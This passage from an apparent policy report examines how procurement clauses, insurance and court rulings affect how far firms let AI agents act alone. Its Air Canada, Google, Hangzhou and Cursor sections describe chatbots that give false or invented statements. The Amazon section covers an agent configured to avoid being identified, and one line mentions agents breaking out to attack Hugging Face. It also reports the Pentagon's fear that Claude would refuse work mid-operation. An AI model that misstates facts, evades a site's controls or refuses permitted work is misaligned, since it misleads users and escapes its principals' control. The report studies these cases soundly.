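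### European clauses and developers' own terms

European public buyers can use model contract clauses that procurement specialists working with the European Commission updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk AI requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The clauses are optional and bind a supplier only if a buyer puts them in a contract.

Developers also impose conditions on their customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. That is closer to a rule on autonomy than anything in GSA's clause, and it binds a business that accepts the terms. But OpenAI can act only on violations it finds out about, and a customer's staff may approve decisions in a system OpenAI can't see.

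| Text | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Human oversight of high-impact uses, "commensurate with the risks" | Federal agencies, which can grant waivers |
| GSA's final clause | "Commercially reasonable means" to oversee, intervene and trace | Vendors whose contracts include it |
| EU model clauses for high-risk AI | A design that lets people oversee the system | Suppliers whose buyers adopt the clauses |
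| ISO/IEC 42001 | A process for managing risks from AI | Organisations that choose certification or agree to it by contract |
| OpenAI's usage policies (October 2025) | Human review of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas | OpenAI's customers |

### When the buyer wants fewer limits

A condition of sale can also remove precautions from every bidder's product. GSA's March draft would have licensed the government to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Baker Botts concluded that the draft overrode vendors' safety policies. If so, an agency could have ignored a developer's rule on human review wherever the law didn't require it.

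In June GSA published a new draft that pulled back from this licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Industry criticism had been heavy, so vendors together may have had more influence than any one would have had negotiating alone. The final clause still overrides a vendor's commercial terms where the two conflict.

The Defense Department put the same demand to Anthropic directly. Anthropic had a contract with the department that Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) values at $200 million. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Only the limit on weapons is about what an AI system may do without a person's approval, since the limit on surveillance would apply even if a person approved every search.

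Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The Pentagon held that private companies should not dictate how the military operates, and it feared that Claude might refuse to work in the middle of an operation and cause deaths.

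A weapons directive the Pentagon issued in 2023 already required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the dispute was largely about who would set the limit. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but it would need Anthropic's agreement to change a limit in the contract. An elected government has a stronger claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight. But Anthropic's point about reliability is a technical judgment that the developer may be better placed to make.

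After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he made the formal determination on March 3, 2026. He also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, and President Trump banned it across the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A buyer normally threatens only its own contract, but the government also tried to take away Anthropic's other customers.

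OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Hegseth's announcement. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits. However, the terms OpenAI published allowed all lawful uses and barred its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen the weapons limit by changing its own policy, unless a law prevented it. If every leading developer had insisted on a limit of its own, the Pentagon would have had to accept one or do without their models. Because a rival was ready to sign, Anthropic's refusal hurt Anthropic much more than the Pentagon.

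### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had acted under two statutes, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that she saw a major weakness in the Pentagon's case, because the government had kept working closely with Anthropic after calling it a threat.

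On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The government had offered evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had cited its terms of use in objecting to a possible operation. The majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

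The rulings are compatible because the statutes differ, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Steptoe. The first law requires a hostile motive, which Lin did not find. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, requires only a risk, whatever the supplier intended. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

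On the majority's reading, a limit that a developer adopts for safety can count as a security risk if it might interrupt the government's work. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that no company could keep a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal determination, which they saw as a sign that he found his reasons afterwards.

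Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

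The dispute shows that a powerful buyer can punish a supplier for keeping a limit, but it doesn't show that buyers in general want looser ones. Few customers can designate a supplier a security risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military uses from their argument that markets favour control. Anthropic also kept both limits. The former officials fear that other developers will now set fewer safeguards, but nothing in the case shows that any has loosened the approval rules in its coding tools or business agents as a result.

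Anthropic also had some bargaining power. The former officials noted that the Pentagon remained interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. A supplier whose product the buyer badly wants may be able to keep conditions that a weaker supplier would have to give up.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers can set a minimum standard in much the same way, since a retailer that needs cover must meet the insurer's conditions whatever its rivals do. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI at all. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI.

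An exclusion can change what a retailer gains by dropping its clerk, even though it doesn't require the retailer to keep one. In the earlier game, loosening was worth 10 to a retailer. Suppose dropping the clerk makes the retailer liable for 12 in harm and its insurer pays 8 of that, at a premium that is the same with or without a clerk. The retailer bears 4, so it drops the clerk. If the insurer excludes AI, the retailer would bear all 12, so it keeps the clerk. The effect on real refund agents is probably smaller, because general liability policies mostly cover injury and damage to other people's property. They don't usually cover a retailer's own losses to fraud, and a customer who is wrongly refused a $15 refund is unlikely to sue.

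The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and links insurance to audits against it. If large customers began to demand this insurance, vendors would have a reason to pass the audit even where no law required it. The audit would still have to test what agents do, not only vendors' procedures.

This cover is hard to price. Insurers have few past claims involving refund agents to study, whereas for nuclear plants they can consult INPO's grades and decades of operating records. They also have to estimate how much of the loss from a refund agent's mistake a court would make the retailer pay.

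## What courts have held when an AI system errs

Courts can make a firm pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. In the first refund example, the retailer gains $800 a week by dropping the $100 limit, but only because customers bear $1,800 of the harm. If it had to repay them in full, it would lose $1,000 a week, so it would keep the clerk. In theory, a deployer that pays for all the harm its agent causes will limit the agent wherever expected damages exceed the gain.

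But customers have to claim before the retailer pays them anything. It keeps its clerk only if they recover more than about 44% of their losses, because it then pays them more than the $800 a week it gains without the clerk. One customer who lost $1,800 might well sue, but hardly any of 120 customers who lost $15 each would. If those customers recover 5% of their losses, the retailer pays $90 and still gains $710 a week.

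A firm's liability also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the retailer installs a good checking program that still misses a tenth of bad refunds. A court might call that reasonable and leave customers with the remaining losses, however many refunds the agent handles. Negligence therefore gives the retailer a reason to check its agent, but less reason to consider how much work the agent should do alone. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate for agents whose risks reasonable care can't eliminate.

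When courts decide what is reasonable, they also consider what other firms do. If most retailers have dropped their clerks, one that did the same can argue that it followed normal practice, much like the shared blame in the retailers' game. A similar argument failed in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, when an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court found the owners liable even though tug owners did not generally carry them.

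### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused the discount.

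In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation over information its chatbot gave a customer. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

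The tribunal handles small claims and, as Business Law Today points out, is not a court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly by relying on contract terms it did not produce, so an airline with clear terms and stronger evidence might do better.

An award of this size is a weak reason to restrict a chatbot. Having staff check 100,000 answers a year at C$1 each would cost the airline as much as about 123 awards like Moffatt's. Moffatt paid C$125 in tribunal fees, which the airline later repaid, and waited until February 2024 for a decision. Few people would go to that trouble over $15.

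### A hiring screen used by many employers

A class action can overcome this problem by combining many people's claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is trying to bring one against a company whose software employers use to sort job applications. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He claims the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

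Workday argued that it was not the employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of employers. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she found employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

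Under this theory, a supplier's risk grows with the authority employers give its program, so it is higher if the program rejects people than if it only sorts applications for a recruiter to read. That could encourage suppliers to keep a person in the process, or merely to say that they do. Workday says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which allege that the software disadvantages certain groups even if nobody intended it.

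As of November 2026, the case had not reached a finding on whether the software discriminates. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action in May 2025. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

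The applicants then asked the judge to certify a wider class, arguing that individual suits would be too costly and complex, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. They contend that Workday applies common screening logic for all its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On November 10 Workday replied that the applicants can't show that the tools treated them all the same way (Hoff's *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). If the court agrees, the applicants may have to sue individually, and most of them probably won't.

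Even a large lawsuit may not reveal how well a hiring screen works. A federal judge ruled that Workday can withhold its bias-testing data from the applicants suing it because attorney-client privilege protects the data, according to Law360. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two other cases that show an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether the employer used AI.

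### False statements in Germany, China and the United States

In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two related publishing companies. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated the companies with subscription traps and other dubious practices, apparently by confusing them with unrelated firms. Google argued that users could check the linked pages. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements because they contained claims found in none of those pages.

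The publishers asked for an injunction, not damages. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, which could deter it from repeating a falsehood even if the victim's loss is small. But the order covers only these statements about these companies. It is also interim, and Google planned to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*.

The court thought Google could check the summaries with suitable control mechanisms, at least by comparing each one with its sources. This resembles automated review, and the court did not expect a person to approve every summary. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that a Hamburg court also held a chatbot's operator liable after Grok falsely claimed that a German association received government money.

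The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in January 2026. A chatbot had invented a university campus, insisted it existed, and promised the user 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. City News Service reports that the user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system can't make a promise on its developer's behalf, and that a developer is liable for errors only if it was at fault. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

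The Canadian tribunal and the Chinese court both denied that a chatbot is a legal person. In Canada this left the airline responsible for the chatbot's words, while in China it meant that the chatbot couldn't bind its developer. The facts explain much of the difference. Moffatt had lost money by relying on what an airline's chatbot told him about that airline's own rules. The Chinese user had asked a general chatbot about a university that its developer didn't run, and couldn't show a loss, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

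OpenAI won a defamation case in a Georgia state court in May 2025. ChatGPT had generated a statement for a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist didn't believe it and never published it. The judge noted OpenAI's warnings about errors and found neither negligence nor damage.

In July 2026, a court rejected Google's attempt to end a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling didn't find Google liable. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta ended in a settlement, which established no rule about liability.

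### Agents on other companies' systems

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that takes actions on a website, whereas the cases above concern what AI systems wrote or whom they screened out. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the store, and Perplexity chose not to send a signal that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued under federal and California laws against unauthorised computer access and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

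The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on August 4. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the decision depended on how the software was built. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, and only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court therefore found that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It called the agent "a tool, not a person", as quoted in Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?*.

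The court limited its ruling to the evidence before it and left Amazon free to bring claims under contract and other laws. A court might rule differently on an agent that connects to a store from its developer's own servers. If other courts follow the reasoning, though, developers could reduce their legal risk without making agents safer, by running them through users' devices.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on the claim. As PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) notes, the company that suffers such a break-in ordinarily pays for the cleanup, which makes the cost an externality.

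| Dispute | Who decided | Result | Money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Small-claims tribunal | Airline liable | C$812.02 | Decided |
| Hangzhou chatbot case | Internet court, first instance | Developer not liable | None | Final |
| Walters v. OpenAI | State trial court | OpenAI not liable | None | Decided without a trial |
| Publishers v. Google | Regional court, Munich | Google must stop repeating the claims | No damages; fines for breaches | Interim |
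| Mobley v. Workday | Federal trial court | Supplier must defend the claim | None so far | Dispute over whether applicants can sue together |
| Starbuck v. Google | State trial court | Google must defend the claim | None so far | Before trial |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Federal appeals court | Injunction overturned | None | Back in the trial court |

Of these disputes, only Moffatt's has led a court or tribunal to award compensation for an AI system's mistake.

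### Who bears the loss under a contract

When a court orders a company to compensate a victim, a contract can shift that loss to another company. Suppose a retailer's refund agent wrongly takes $5,000 from a customer and a court orders the retailer to repay it. If the agent's vendor has agreed to cover such losses, the retailer gets its money back and has little reason to lower the agent's limit. If the retailer bears the loss, it has good reason to restrict the agent, but the vendor has less reason to improve it.

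Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a large AI provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms could lead customers who read them to set tighter limits on what AI agents may do alone, but a small business that accepts them unread may learn of the risk only after a loss. The terms also protect the provider when a customer keeps the provider's default settings.

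Contracts generally bind only the parties to them, so a job applicant who never agreed to an employer's contract with Workday can still sue Workday. In *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell expects the Workday case to lead to disputes between suppliers and employers over who must cover the other's losses. Hill (2026) reports in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* that an enforcement attorney for New York state has also warned that terms of service may not fully protect an agent's maker if the agent mishandles users' money.

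### What new statutes change

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas the Hangzhou court treated a chatbot's answers as a service. The directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. A developer can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

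However, the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, not discrimination or purely financial losses. It would not help a shopper if an agent refused a $15 refund, or an applicant if a screening tool unfairly rejected them. It also mainly targets manufacturers, so it adds little liability risk for a retailer that only uses an agent.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a federal bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill could expose developers and the businesses that run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack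 other systems.

### Whether firms changed their practice

No study appears to have measured whether such rulings lead firms to narrow what their AI systems may do alone, and individual cases offer only hints. Air Canada told Moffatt in February 2023, a year before it lost the case, that it had noted the error so it could update the chatbot. Days after the ruling, the technology site Ars Technica found no chatbot on the airline's support pages. If Air Canada removed it because of the case, that would be a clear example of narrowing. But the airline didn't confirm that it had, and worldwide publicity may have mattered more than the C$812 it was ordered to pay.

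Before the Munich court ruled, Google's summaries had begun to include a warning not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company of a similar kind. The change corrected one answer but didn't affect what the system could publish without review.

A company can also respond to an AI system's error without a court ruling. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how a support bot at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, invented a company policy that Cursor then disowned. Cursor said it would label AI-written support emails, but the bot could still answer customers.

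The lawsuit against Workday doesn't seem to have driven away all large customers either. Johns Hopkins, Maryland's largest private employer, was preparing to move much of its hiring to Workday while the case was pending, according to The Spokesman-Review, though it might not use Workday's optional AI tools. A better test would compare the permissions that similar firms set before and after a ruling, in places where the ruling applies and places where it doesn't.

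### When liability deters too much or too little

The Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, and the Ninth Circuit thought an injunction against Perplexity would restrict the development of emerging AI, according to Retail Insight Network.

This can happen because a firm may pay for all of an agent's mistakes without collecting all of its benefits. Suppose that letting an agent pay refunds alone saves customers time worth $1,000 a week, saves the retailer $300 and causes $500 in harm. The combined net gain is $800. But a retailer that pays for all the harm loses $200, so it keeps the clerk unless faster refunds bring in enough extra business.

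Liability could also preserve human checks that do little. If courts accept a clerk's signature as proof of care, a retailer may keep a tired clerk even when a checking program would catch more fraud. Liang advises AI providers in China to keep logs and records of their warnings to users as evidence for court. Such records can help a company defend itself even if its error rate stays the same.

Large firms can absorb a judgment that would bankrupt a start-up, so liability may protect them from new rivals. A start-up's lack of money can also make it less careful. If a start-up with $1 million in assets faces a 1% chance of causing $50 million in harm, the expected harm is $500,000. The start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10,000. Compulsory insurance would give it more reason to be careful if the premium rose with the risk.
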